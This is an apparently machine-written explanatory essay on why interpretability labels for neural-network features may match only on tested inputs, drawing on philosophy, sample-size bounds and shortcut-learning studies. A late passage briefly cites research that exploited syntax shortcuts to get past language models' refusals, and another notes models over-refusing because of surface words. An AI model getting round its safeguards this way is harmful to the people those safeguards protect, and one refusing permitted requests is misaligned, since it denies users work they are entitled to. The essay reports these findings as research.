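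In Kripke's own solution, an answer is correct if it survives a community's practice of correcting its members. Barman and colleagues point out that a community corrects speakers all the time, whereas a benchmark only compares a language model's answers with a fixed record of past judgements. Most feature labels also get only a fixed test, since researchers score a label once on a set of excerpts and may never look at it again.

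### A network's answer on a new input

A network's dispositions are much easier to find out than a person's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers can compute what a network does on any given input, so its output is already determined even for a message nobody has typed yet. A language model also has a maximum input length, so it has finitely many possible inputs, although far too many to try. Kripke's first objection is therefore not much of a problem here.

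His second objection still applies. The invented feature's activity on the battle lesson is a mistake if the feature represents harmful requests, but not if it represents violent vocabulary. Even a list of the feature's values on every possible input would not show which were errors. Someone who had the list could see that "violent vocabulary" fits more of the values, which would be a good reason to change the label. But choosing between "a perfect detector of violent words" and "a poor detector of harmful requests" would still depend on a view about what the feature is for.

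Philosophers disagree about where that view should come from. Williams and colleagues mention several things that might determine the content of an internal pattern, including the inputs that produce it, the behaviour it leads to, the training examples and its relations to other patterns. These can support different interpretations. The inputs that activate the invented feature suggest "violent vocabulary", but if strong activation made the chatbot refuse, its effect on behaviour would suggest something closer to "reasons to refuse".

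Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from work by Jacqueline Harding (2023) for saying that a pattern represents a property:

1. *Information*: the pattern correlates with the property, so that a probe could read the property from it.
2. *Use*: the model relies on this information, so that removing it makes the model worse at its task.
3. *Misrepresentation*: putting the pattern into the activations for an input without the property makes the model more likely to treat that input as having it.

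The third condition allows for mistakes, which a record of activations alone cannot do. The conditions exclude many bad labels, such as one for a property that the network's activations encode but the network never uses. They are less effective at separating similar labels. For example, violent vocabulary and harmful requests usually occur together, so removing a "violent vocabulary" pattern could make a chatbot worse at refusing harmful requests. A test of the "use" condition on ordinary requests would then support both "violent vocabulary" and "harmful request" as labels.

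Arithmetic allows a cleaner comparison because the intended rule is exact. Barman and colleagues found that language models got almost every addition exactly right when the numbers were of lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. The researchers tried six methods from the literature for extending the range. Many helped, some significantly, but none eliminated the collapse.

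In their view, a model that had learned to add would get gradually worse on longer numbers, if only because of limits on memory and precision, so a sudden collapse suggests that it had learned something tied to the training lengths. They also mention earlier work in which the way a model represents positions in a text strongly affects how well its addition extends to longer numbers. The model could therefore be applying the right rule but losing track of the digits. Accuracy figures alone can't distinguish these explanations, which is Kripke's problem with mistakes again. The figures do show that the function a network computes can match addition almost perfectly on familiar inputs and be quite different from it elsewhere.

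### Why networks might share human concepts

Labels may still often be right. One reason for optimism is the *natural abstractions* hypothesis, which AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021. It holds that some concepts summarize the world so well that many different learners, human or artificial, will arrive at them. Knowing that an object is a tree lets a person predict a lot about it, including roughly how it will look next year and what happens if someone saws through it. Grouping trees together would also help a network that has to predict text or images about the same world.

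Ayonrinde and Jaburi list several theories that lead to a similar conclusion. One is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that networks' internal representations tend to become more alike as the networks get larger and predict better. If these theories are right, we would expect results like the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which was active on text about the bridge in several languages.

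Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adapt an argument from the philosophy of science. Hilary Putnam argued that scientific theories predict new results so well that it would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true and if the things they describe, such as electrons, did not exist. This is the *no-miracles argument*. The version for neural networks goes as follows:

1. Trained networks make accurate predictions on inputs they have never seen, in tasks as different as playing Go and writing code.
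2. If their internal representations corresponded to nothing in the world, this success would be a miracle.
3. It is more reasonable to believe that the representations do correspond, at least approximately, to real things and regularities.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then apply the argument a second time, to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation accurately predicts the activations at every layer, and changing those activations has the expected effects, it would be a strange coincidence if the explanation were badly wrong. Most labels fall far short of this standard. Researchers usually test only whether a label predicts where one feature is active in a few dozen excerpts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suspect that the significance tests people run are often much too weak to establish that an explanation is faithful.

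The first version of the argument gives reason to think that a successful network has learned something real. But violent vocabulary is real, and so is its correlation with harmful requests, so it would be no miracle if a network that relied on it did well on ordinary messages. The argument helps distinguish a meaningful feature from a meaningless one, but it doesn't help choose between two labels that both name real things.

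The natural abstractions hypothesis is a better answer to this worry, because it predicts that networks will find the same groupings as people. Even so, learners can share a concept and still disagree about its boundary. A feature's disagreement set would not be very worrying if it held only borderline cases, such as the novelist's question about poisons. It would be worse if it contained a clear case, such as the question about the elderly relative's tea. If the hypothesis is true, failures on clear cases are less likely for concepts that summarise the world well, but how well "harm" or "deception" does this is an open question.

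Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network has a single correct set of parts to find. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells, and none of these is the single correct level of description. SAEs of different sizes also divide the same activations at different levels of detail. On this view, several sets of features may describe a network equally well, and the choice between them depends on whether the researcher wants to control its outputs, explain them or detect deception. Even if people and networks share many concepts, a particular dictionary's entry may be broader or narrower than the shared concept.

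### Patterns without a human name

A network may also have concepts that people lack. People could learn some of these with good explanations, but others might be impossible to translate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the untranslatable ones *alien concepts* and say that interpretability as a whole might fail if a network relied heavily on them. They conjecture that networks don't, but leave the argument for this to future work. They also think that networks' current concepts differ from people's.

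Buckner's view is based on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs designed to fool a network, such as a photograph of a panda with changes too small for people to see. Researchers first assumed that networks misclassified these images because they had memorised accidental details of their training data. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues found evidence that the networks were often using patterns that people cannot recognise but that help classify ordinary photographs. Buckner concludes that such patterns can't all be noise.

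He also warns against the opposite conclusion, that anything that helps with prediction must be a real property of the thing in the picture. It might be an *artefact*, a product of how an instrument or brain processes its input. A lens flare in a photograph helps show where the light was and how bright it was, but there was no flare in the scene itself. Someone who mistook a flare in a science-fiction film for a weapon being fired would be giving a real pattern in the image the wrong label.

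Buckner describes how, while he was working in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest on his cycling route reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. It happened nowhere else during his time there, so whenever he had an aura, he was cycling through that forest on a sunny day. Someone who studied only those sunny rides could have labelled the aura "the forest", and the label would have fitted every observation. But a flickering lamp in a city might also have set off the aura, and cycling through the forest on a dull day would not have.

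Some patterns that people can't recognise may be real properties. Many animals have an extra type of colour-detecting cell in their eyes, so a bird can see strong contrasts in feathers that look uniformly dark to most people. The contrasts are real, but people have no words for them. Buckner speculates that networks that predict how proteins fold may rely on similar patterns. He cites a result in which AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system, beat the best conventional models on 40 of 43 test proteins. A researcher who tried to label such a pattern would have to settle for the closest human concept, and the pattern and the concept would differ on some inputs.

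To tell artefacts from real properties, Buckner recommends working out which design choices produce which artefacts, checking whether different methods find the same pattern, and intervening. Medication that stopped the aura would leave the forest unchanged, which shows that the aura is not part of the forest. Using a network's pattern to make a protein fold in a chosen way would be strong evidence that the pattern was real. He admits that this test may be too strict for some sciences. What counts as an artefact also depends on the investigation's purpose, since a film director may add lens flares deliberately.

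Researchers who compare different methods need to know what to vary. If every network they compare shares the design choice that causes an artefact, every network will have the artefact. Networks can also agree with each other and still disagree with people. Buckner notes that an adversarial image made to fool one network often fools others with different designs and training data, and that the networks often make the same mistake. He takes this as a sign that they have learned the same useful patterns, which people do not see.

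## How much does agreement on tested examples prove?

The grue and quus puzzles show that no number of agreeing examples can rule out a disagreement somewhere. Still, if researchers choose their examples at random and a feature agrees with its label on all of them, disagreements are probably rare among inputs from the same source. The more examples they test, the rarer they can infer disagreements to be.

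### The rule of three

Doctors have the same problem when a new treatment has caused no complications so far. Suppose a feature and its label disagree on a share p of all inputs, and researchers test n random inputs independently of each other. Each input has a probability of 1 − p of showing agreement, so the probability of n agreements is (1 − p)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, set this expression equal to 0.05 and solve for p. The result is the 95 per cent upper bound:

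p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were higher than this bound, a test with no disagreements would happen less than one time in 20. For n above 30, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this "rule of three" when they read about an operation with a complication rate of zero.

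| Agreeing examples | Upper bound on the disagreement rate | Disagreements that could remain in 100 million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.2 million |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 100 |

The bound is only an upper limit, and the true rate may well be zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that a cautious upper bound can backfire when people use it in later predictions or decisions. They prefer to start from what is already known about the event and keep track of how likely each possible rate is. If every disagreement rate from 0 to 100 per cent seemed equally likely before the test, 1,000 agreements would bring the expected rate to about 0.1 per cent, a third of the bound. Another common "neutral" starting point gives about 0.05 per cent. Winkler and colleagues see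 such conflicts between neutral starting points as a further reason to use real prior knowledge.

For a rare feature, agreement on random text proves very little. Suppose a feature is active on 1 excerpt in 10,000, which is high for a typical SAE feature, and its label describes something completely different but equally rare. The feature and label disagree on only 2 excerpts in 10,000, so they have an 82 per cent chance of agreeing on all of 1,000 random excerpts. That agreement would correctly bound the disagreement rate at 0.3 per cent even though the label is entirely wrong.

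Researchers can limit how often a feature and its label might disagree by taking two separate samples. If 1,000 random excerpts on which the feature is active all fit the label, they can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 0.3 per cent of its activations in that corpus are on text that doesn't fit. If the feature is active on all of 1,000 random excerpts that fit the label, the same bound applies to how often it misses such text, although this sample is harder to collect.

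### Why the strongest examples don't count

Carter and Woolson's formula assumes independent patients, and the examples used to support a label often violate the equivalent assumption. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 excerpts in a corpus, and researchers read the 40 with the strongest activations and find that all of them fit the label. If they had chosen the 40 at random, they could conclude that at most 7.2 per cent of the 10,000 are false firings. Because they chose the strongest 40, the other 9,960 had no chance of selection, and all of them could be false firings. The bound doesn't apply to examples from a deliberate search for disagreements either, although finding a disagreement is very informative.

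Random excerpts can also depend on each other. If 1,000 excerpts come from just 20 websites and each site uses language in its own way, the concept and label may agree on all of a site's excerpts or on none. In the worst case, the test amounts to 20 independent examples, and the bound is 14 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

A third problem arises when researchers choose the label to fit the examples. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recall a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. Some places matched by chance because the analysis compared so many without correcting for the number of comparisons.

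A labelling model that looks for a description of 40 excerpts is also comparing many candidates. Suppose it picks the best of a million possible labels using 1,000 random examples, and the winner agrees with the feature on all of them. Allowing for the chance that a bad label survived by luck, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of disagreement is about (3 + ln 1,000,000)/1,000, or 1.7 per cent. If the chosen label also agrees with the feature on 1,000 fresh examples, the bound returns to 0.3 per cent. Chen found that popular scoring software reuses some of the labelling excerpts in the test, which is a problem because those examples are not fresh.

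### When the mix of inputs changes

Even a properly random test only supports conclusions about the *distribution* it samples, meaning the mix of inputs and how often each kind occurs. Suppose questions about medicine doses make up 1 in 100,000 test texts, and a feature labelled "harmful request" wrongly activates on every one of them. A random sample of 1,000 texts has about a 1 per cent chance of containing a dose question, so the test will almost certainly miss the error. If a company uses the feature in a health chatbot where 1 message in 10 is a dose question, the feature will be wrong on 10 per cent of messages.

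The *density ratio* measures how much more common a kind of input has become. For dose questions it is 0.1 / 0.00001 = 10,000. In the worst case, all the remaining disagreements are among the inputs whose share has grown most, so the bound must be multiplied by the same ratio. That gives 10,000 × 0.3 per cent = 3,000 per cent, which is uninformative because no rate can exceed 100 per cent.

To guarantee an error rate of at most 1 per cent in the chatbot, researchers would have to bound the error rate on the test distribution at 1 per cent divided by 10,000, or one in a million. By the rule of three, this takes about 3 million agreeing examples. A random sample of that size contains only about 30 dose questions, and nearly all the other texts provide no information about them. If researchers knew that dose questions would matter, they could learn about as much by collecting 30 on purpose.

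Some inputs have no test coverage, such as messages in a language missing from the corpus. Their density ratio is infinite, so no number of agreeing examples gives a bound.

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove a version of this result for rules that a system learns from examples. They use the inverse ratio, the probability of a set of inputs in the old distribution divided by its probability in the new one. They take its lowest value, r, over all sets that make up at least a share ε of the new inputs. The number of examples needed to guarantee an error rate of at most ε on the new distribution grows roughly in proportion to 1/(ε × r). With ε = 0.01 and r = 0.0001, this is a million, which is then multiplied by a factor that is larger when the system can choose from a more flexible set of rules. There is no guarantee if r is 0, and Aaronson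 and colleagues say this may be true of most cases people care about in practice.

### Adding the size of the shift

An older approach adds a term for the shift instead of multiplying by a ratio. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider cases such as a spam filter that a company trains on one group's email and then gives to a new user. They prove that the error rate on the new data is at most the sum of three quantities:

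- *The error rate on the old data.*
- *The divergence between the old and new data.* Any two rules that the system could have learned disagree on some set of inputs. The divergence term is the largest amount by which the share of inputs in any such set differs between the old and new data.
- *The combined error of the best single rule.* This is the lowest total of old and new error rates that any one available rule can achieve. If users disagree about what counts as spam, for example, no rule will suit everyone.

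Suppose the only change in the health chatbot is the growing share of dose questions, and one available rule sorts all messages correctly. The old error is at most 0.3 per cent, the divergence at most 10 per cent and the combined error 0, so the new error is at most 10.3 per cent, a much more useful bound than 3,000 per cent. But if the divergence is 10 per cent, more agreeing examples cannot bring the bound below 10 per cent.

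Researchers can estimate the divergence without labelling new data by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The easier they are to tell apart, the larger the divergence. A linear classifier could tell apart the four text collections in the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, so the divergence between them is probably close to its maximum and the bound close to useless. The estimate also has a margin of error. For a linear probe on BERT's 768 activations, getting this margin below one percentage point would take billions of unlabelled texts, according to the formula from Ben-David and colleagues.

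The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Aaronson and colleagues imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. If that pixel is yellow in every new photograph, a classifier can separate old photographs from new ones perfectly, so the divergence may be as large as possible even though a sensible cat detector would work just as well as before.

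The third quantity is necessary even when the old and new inputs look alike. Suppose the old data are the odd numbers up to a million, all labelled "no", and the new data are the even numbers in the same range, all labelled "yes". The system can learn only rules of the form "yes below some cut-off, no above it". Any stretch of the number line contains almost the same share of the old numbers as of the new ones, so the divergence is nearly zero. But the best rule for the old data answers "no" everywhere, or almost everywhere, and is wrong about nearly all the new numbers.

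*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that learning can fail even when each input has the same correct label in the training distribution and the new one. It proves that without labelled examples from the new distribution, no method is sure to work unless the two distributions are similar and a single available rule does well on both. Giving extra weight to old examples that resemble the new ones can greatly improve the result in one case and make it much worse in another, even though the training data look the same in both.

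People still need to judge some user messages to check a probe, however many unlabelled messages are available. Unlabelled messages can show that the mix of messages has changed, but not whether the probe and the label still agree.

### Rules that depend on few variables

People can often apply what they have learned to very different circumstances, and Aaronson and colleagues try to explain when this should work. They assume that each input is a list of separate variables, such as a person's age, occupation and place of birth. They also assume that the correct rule is *sparse*, meaning it depends on at most k of the n variables, and that the learner considers only sparse rules. In the grue puzzle, "green" depends only on the kind of stone, while "grue" also depends on the time, so a learner limited to one variable can't choose "grue".

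Their theorem concerns a learned rule that agrees with the correct rule on every training example. With enough examples, the learned rule's error rate on a new distribution is very likely to be small, provided that the variables used by either rule have the same joint distribution as before. All other variables may change in any way. The learner doesn't need to know in advance which variables matter. Not knowing adds a term proportional to k log n to the number of examples needed, where n is the total number of variables and k is the number a rule can use, so going from 1,000 variables to a million only doubles that term. A more general version allows the distribution of the relevant variables to shift too, as long as the old and new distributions overlap, but it requires more examples when the overlap is smaller.

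The condition has to cover the variables in the learned rule as well as those in the correct one. In the cat-and-dog case, a network could learn "cat if the pixel is red, dog if it is yellow" for photographs of cats, and the reverse for photographs of dogs. This rule is always right while the pixel is red and always wrong once it is yellow. Because the rule depends on the pixel, whose distribution has changed, the theorem does not apply to it.

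An experiment with United States census data shows how using fewer columns of data can help a model on unfamiliar inputs. Aaronson and colleagues trained a simple model on about 81,000 people in California to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and tested it on about 59,000 people in Texas. They varied how many of the 711 columns the model used. On Californians it had not seen, its balanced accuracy was 87.5 per cent with about 100 columns and 87.6 per cent with about 700. In Texas, it was 86.8 per cent with about 100 columns but only 77.3 per cent with about 700. Someone who tested only in California would have had almost no reason to prefer either model. Aaronson and colleagues note that the experiment doesn't verify their overlap condition, because they compared the columns one at a time and don't know which ones the correct rule uses.

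It is hard to show that a feature's label meets the theorem's conditions, because text doesn't come with an agreed list of variables. Goodman's problem arises here too, since anyone can define a variable that makes a strange rule look sparse. Aaronson and colleagues partly address this with a second version, which lets a rule depend on a few directions instead of a few variables. A linear probe fits this version well, because it depends on a single direction in the activations. But the theorem also requires the correct rule to depend on only a few directions, and nobody knows whether "harmful request" does. This version also needs more examples, because its bound can grow in proportion to the number of activations rather than to its logarithm.

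The overlap condition is an even bigger obstacle. Suppose the feature depends on whether a text contains violent words, while its label depends on whether the user intends harm. These two variables can combine in four ways, but the researchers' test texts cover only two, harmful requests with violent words and harmless requests without them. The tests include no polite requests for help poisoning someone and no requests for lessons about battles, so the condition fails if users send either. To check the condition in general, researchers would need to know which variables the feature depends on, which is what they hoped to learn from the label.

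If the correct rule is only approximately sparse, another version of the theorem gives a weaker guarantee, that the error on new data is at most (opt + λ)/r + ε. Here opt is the lowest training error that any available rule can achieve, λ is the lowest sum of training error and error on new data, and r measures the overlap. If opt is 1 per cent, λ is 2 per cent and r is 0.1, the bound is 30 per cent plus ε.

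### A description that matched until the structure changed

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested how far an accurate description of a network can be trusted on new inputs. They trained small transformers on strings of correctly matched brackets, such as "([]{})", with 20 types of bracket and at most 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the latest opening bracket that is still unmatched. The models did this almost perfectly, even on strings with new patterns of opening and closing brackets, but their accuracy on deeper nesting was about 75 per cent.

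The models find the matching bracket through *attention*, in which a transformer compares each token with earlier ones and takes information from the best matches. The comparison uses 32 numbers per token. Researchers often simplify such numbers to make them easier to interpret, so Friedman and colleagues kept only the few directions that best captured the variation in 1,000 training strings, then ran the models with the simplified comparisons.

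With four directions, the simplified models made the same predictions as the originals nearly 100 per cent of the time on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, their predictions often differed, although the original models still worked. A researcher who studied the simplified models would have wrongly expected the originals to fail. When the simplified models made errors, they tended to pick a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one, which suggests that they had kept whether the nesting depth was odd or even but lost some of the detail about the exact depth.

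Another simplification makes a model attend only to its single best match and doesn't depend on any data. It behaved like the original model on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting. A description can therefore understate or overstate how well a model handles unfamiliar inputs, and it can pass one off-distribution test and fail another.

Friedman and colleagues also trained models to predict the next character in Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but there was no clear drop on more deeply nested Java. The gap was larger for tasks that need precise copying. Simplifying one part of a model reduced its agreement with the original to 75 per cent on repeated words in Java, and to as little as 61 per cent in other languages. The models were small and the researchers simplified one component at a time, so the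 gaps may differ in size in large language models.

Simplified models and human labels are both descriptions that people derive from a limited set of inputs. Friedman and colleagues suggest that more varied inputs could reduce the gaps, though perhaps not remove them. Some of the information a network needs for unusual inputs may account for very little of the variation in its activations, and a method that keeps only the largest patterns will discard it.

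They compare this with research on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists used to study its cells with simple bars and grids. Later work with more natural images found cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background. Experiments with simple patterns could never have revealed what those cells do.

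## When have learned concepts matched labels only on familiar data?

The best-documented cases of networks matching a human label on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones come from image recognition. Labels such as "cow" or "pneumonia" are easier to check than "harmful request", so researchers can count the errors. The classic studies date from 2018 to 2020, when networks were much smaller than today's.

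### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. All the training stars are at the top right or bottom left, and all the moons are in the other two corners. The network sorts new pictures with the same layout very well, but does no better than guessing when the shapes are elsewhere, because it learned position instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons are smaller than the stars.

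Those pictures can be classified equally well by shape or by position. So can the pictures in a *held-out* test, which uses examples set aside from the same collection, because the stars are in the same corners there. Such a test catches a network that has merely memorised its training pictures, but not one that has learned a shortcut. The network's design also matters. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have learned this shortcut.

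"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" also recounts a researcher's story about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were telling the colours apart by the smell of the paint.

### Animals in familiar places

Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so grass is a useful sign of a cow. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested a commercial image-recognition service on photographs of cows. It labelled a photograph of cows in a pasture "cow" with 99 per cent confidence, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for two photographs of cows by the sea.

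A few photographs are weak evidence, so Beery and colleagues built a controlled test from *camera traps*, fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. Their dataset has 57,868 images of 15 classes of animal, taken at 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained a network on 13,553 images taken at ten locations on even days of the month, then tested it on odd-day images from the same locations and on images from nine others.

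The network misclassified 19.06 per cent of the animals at the familiar locations and 41.04 per cent at the new ones. Both sets of locations were in the same region and had a similar overall mix of animals, so unfamiliar species don't explain the difference. An ordinary random split would have put images from every location in both the training and test sets, so it would not have measured the error rate at new locations.

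The split shows that the network depended on something about each place, but doesn't identify what. To reduce the influence of background, the obvious candidate, Beery and colleagues cropped every image to a box around the animal. Errors fell to 8.14 per cent at familiar locations and 19.56 per cent at new ones. Lighting and camera type, which also vary between locations, may account for some of the remaining gap.

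Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, suggested handling a new region by using a general detector to find the animals, then training a classifier on a small set of labelled images from that region. *WildIng* (2026) used the same dataset, along with images from the Serengeti, to test a model designed to cope with changes of region.

### Hospitals and metal tokens

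Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and Indiana University's hospital network. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2 per cent of the NIH images and 1.0 per cent of the Indiana images. They used images from NIH and Mount Sinai to train a network to detect pneumonia, then tested it on new patients from those two sources and on the Indiana images.

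| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network scored higher on the two hospitals it was trained on together than on either one alone. In the combined test, most of the pairs used to calculate AUROC contain a pneumonia case from Mount Sinai and a healthy case from NIH, so recognising the hospital is usually enough to rank them correctly. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

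A separate network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for 99.95 per cent of NIH images and 99.98 per cent of Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps of the most influential regions highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Removing the tokens would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

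The strongest evidence came from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues trained on datasets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals, Mount Sinai and NIH. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the AUROC was 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 there and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

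Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are imprecise, and scores at outside hospitals were significantly lower in only three of five comparisons. Mount Sinai also used a looser standard than the other two hospitals, labeling an image as pneumonia if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, so part of the disagreement came from different definitions of pneumonia.

A good score at a second hospital doesn't prove that a network has learned to recognise a disease either. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, and the networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. Swapping the left/right markers between a positive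 and a negative image changed the predictions far more than swapping random patches did. But DeGrave and colleagues also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the angle of the X-ray at new hospitals. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both places, a network that relies on it will score well at the second hospital too.

Careful data collection can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative COVID-19 X-rays in a public dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Some medical systems do transfer to new data, such as a breast cancer detector cited in *CheXpedition* (2020) that worked on American data after training only on British data. *CheXpedition* also cites a review in which only 6 per cent of studies of diagnostic imaging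 AI had tested their systems on outside data.

### Equal scores, different rules

Some shortcuts improve a network's score on familiar data. In one study of skin cancer, a network relied on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, so ignoring it would have lowered the network's score. In other cases the intended rule would score just as well as the shortcut, so the data don't favor either one. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can produce many networks with equally good held-out scores.

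Researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They changed only the random seed, the number that determines such things as a network's starting values. The copies were almost equally accurate on held-out photographs, averaging 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points.

D'Amour and colleagues then gave them *stress tests*, which check how a network behaves on deliberately chosen inputs. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy dropped to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's held-out score did not clearly correlate with its score on any of these corrupted images, so picking the best copy on the ordinary test would be almost no help in finding the one that handled pixelation best. Two copies gave different answers on 24.5 per cent of ordinary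 photographs of 113 kinds of object, and on 50.9 per cent of photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual settings.

The same thing happened with ten networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Their scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. If the data had led every network to the same bad rule, all ten should have failed in much the same way. Instead, their scores depended partly on a random number with no medical significance.

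### Patterns people cannot see

People can see grass and metal tokens once someone points them out, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) studies patterns that people don't notice at all and that adversarial examples exploit. The paper uses "feature" for any number computed from an input, whether or not a network computes it. Suppose the label y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature f is *useful* if the average of y × f(x) over images x is above zero, and *robust* if the average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to every image.

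For example, suppose the average for some fine texture is 0.5, and the worst small changes reduce it by 0.8, to −0.3. The texture is a useful *non-robust feature* because it helps sort ordinary photographs, but those small changes make it indicate the wrong animal.

To test how well a network could learn from such patterns alone, Ilyas and colleagues altered the pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They changed each picture very slightly until an ordinary network put it in a new class, then labelled it with that class. An altered dog still looked like a dog to people but might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with the correct labels. It was right 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for a network trained on the original pictures.

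Altering a picture could have made its visible content match the new label slightly better, which might explain that result. A stricter version chose the new label based on the old one, so every picture of a dog might be relabelled as a cat. A network that learned the visible shapes from these pictures would label dogs as cats in the test and do worse than guessing. The network trained on them got 43.7 per cent right, so it must have learned from patterns that the tiny alterations had changed.

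*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), however, argues that many non-robust features may respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates images that exploit useful patterns from those that exploit a flaw in one network's weights. Buckner describes experiments by Zhou and Firestone (2019) in which people looked at nonsense images made to fool networks and guessed the networks' answers well above chance, so at least some of these patterns are apparently not completely hidden from people.

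Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a network that relies on non-robust features can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. A feature labelled "dog" might respond partly to a texture people can't see, and the label would still fit every ordinary photograph anyone checked.

### Larger models and broader data

Using a larger network and more training data helps up to a point. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their test with 30 copies of a larger network, first trained on a much bigger collection of images. Average accuracy on the pixelated photographs rose from 19.7 to 55.5 per cent, and two copies disagreed on 25.3 per cent of the objects in unusual settings, down from 50.9. But they disagreed on only 9.4 per cent of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object, so most of the differences still didn't show up on the ordinary test.

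Researchers have since found shortcuts in large vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) identified 124 misleading patterns and tested 15 models, and even the best models of the time frequently relied on them. Further training on synthetic examples helped the models with patterns they had not seen, but reduced their overall performance. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still describes models that may rely on the background when the object is missing. It reports better performance after weakening the link between objects and backgrounds in the data.

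*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models associate particular sentence structures with particular subjects and can use structure as a shortcut. The researchers used this to get past models' refusals. They call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm what those models had trained on, and they did not test reasoning models. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) deliberately varied the strength of such misleading associations, which led to confident errors that persisted in larger models and escaped standard detectors, including probes on the models' activations.

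Safety training can create shortcuts too. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) studies models that learned to refuse requests because of particular words or formatting. Its training method made the models safer and reduced unnecessary refusals, but the tests covered only open-source models, and nobody yet knows whether it works on much larger ones.

### How far the comparison applies to features

A linear probe is a classifier, so all of this applies to it. Smith and colleagues nearly trained a probe that would have detected question marks under the label "harmful intent". It would have relied on a shortcut, as the X-ray networks did.

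Unlike a classifier, an SAE feature gets its label after training. Training corrects a classifier each time it mistakes a cow for something else, but it rewards an SAE only for accurate reconstruction with few entries, so nothing pushes an entry to match the word "cow". In one way this makes the precedent more worrying, because the X-ray networks missed their label at new hospitals even after many thousands of corrections towards it. Adding correctly labelled photographs from new locations would bring an animal classifier closer to its label, but adding more training text has no comparable effect on an SAE feature, whose match with its label depends on someone choosing the right words.

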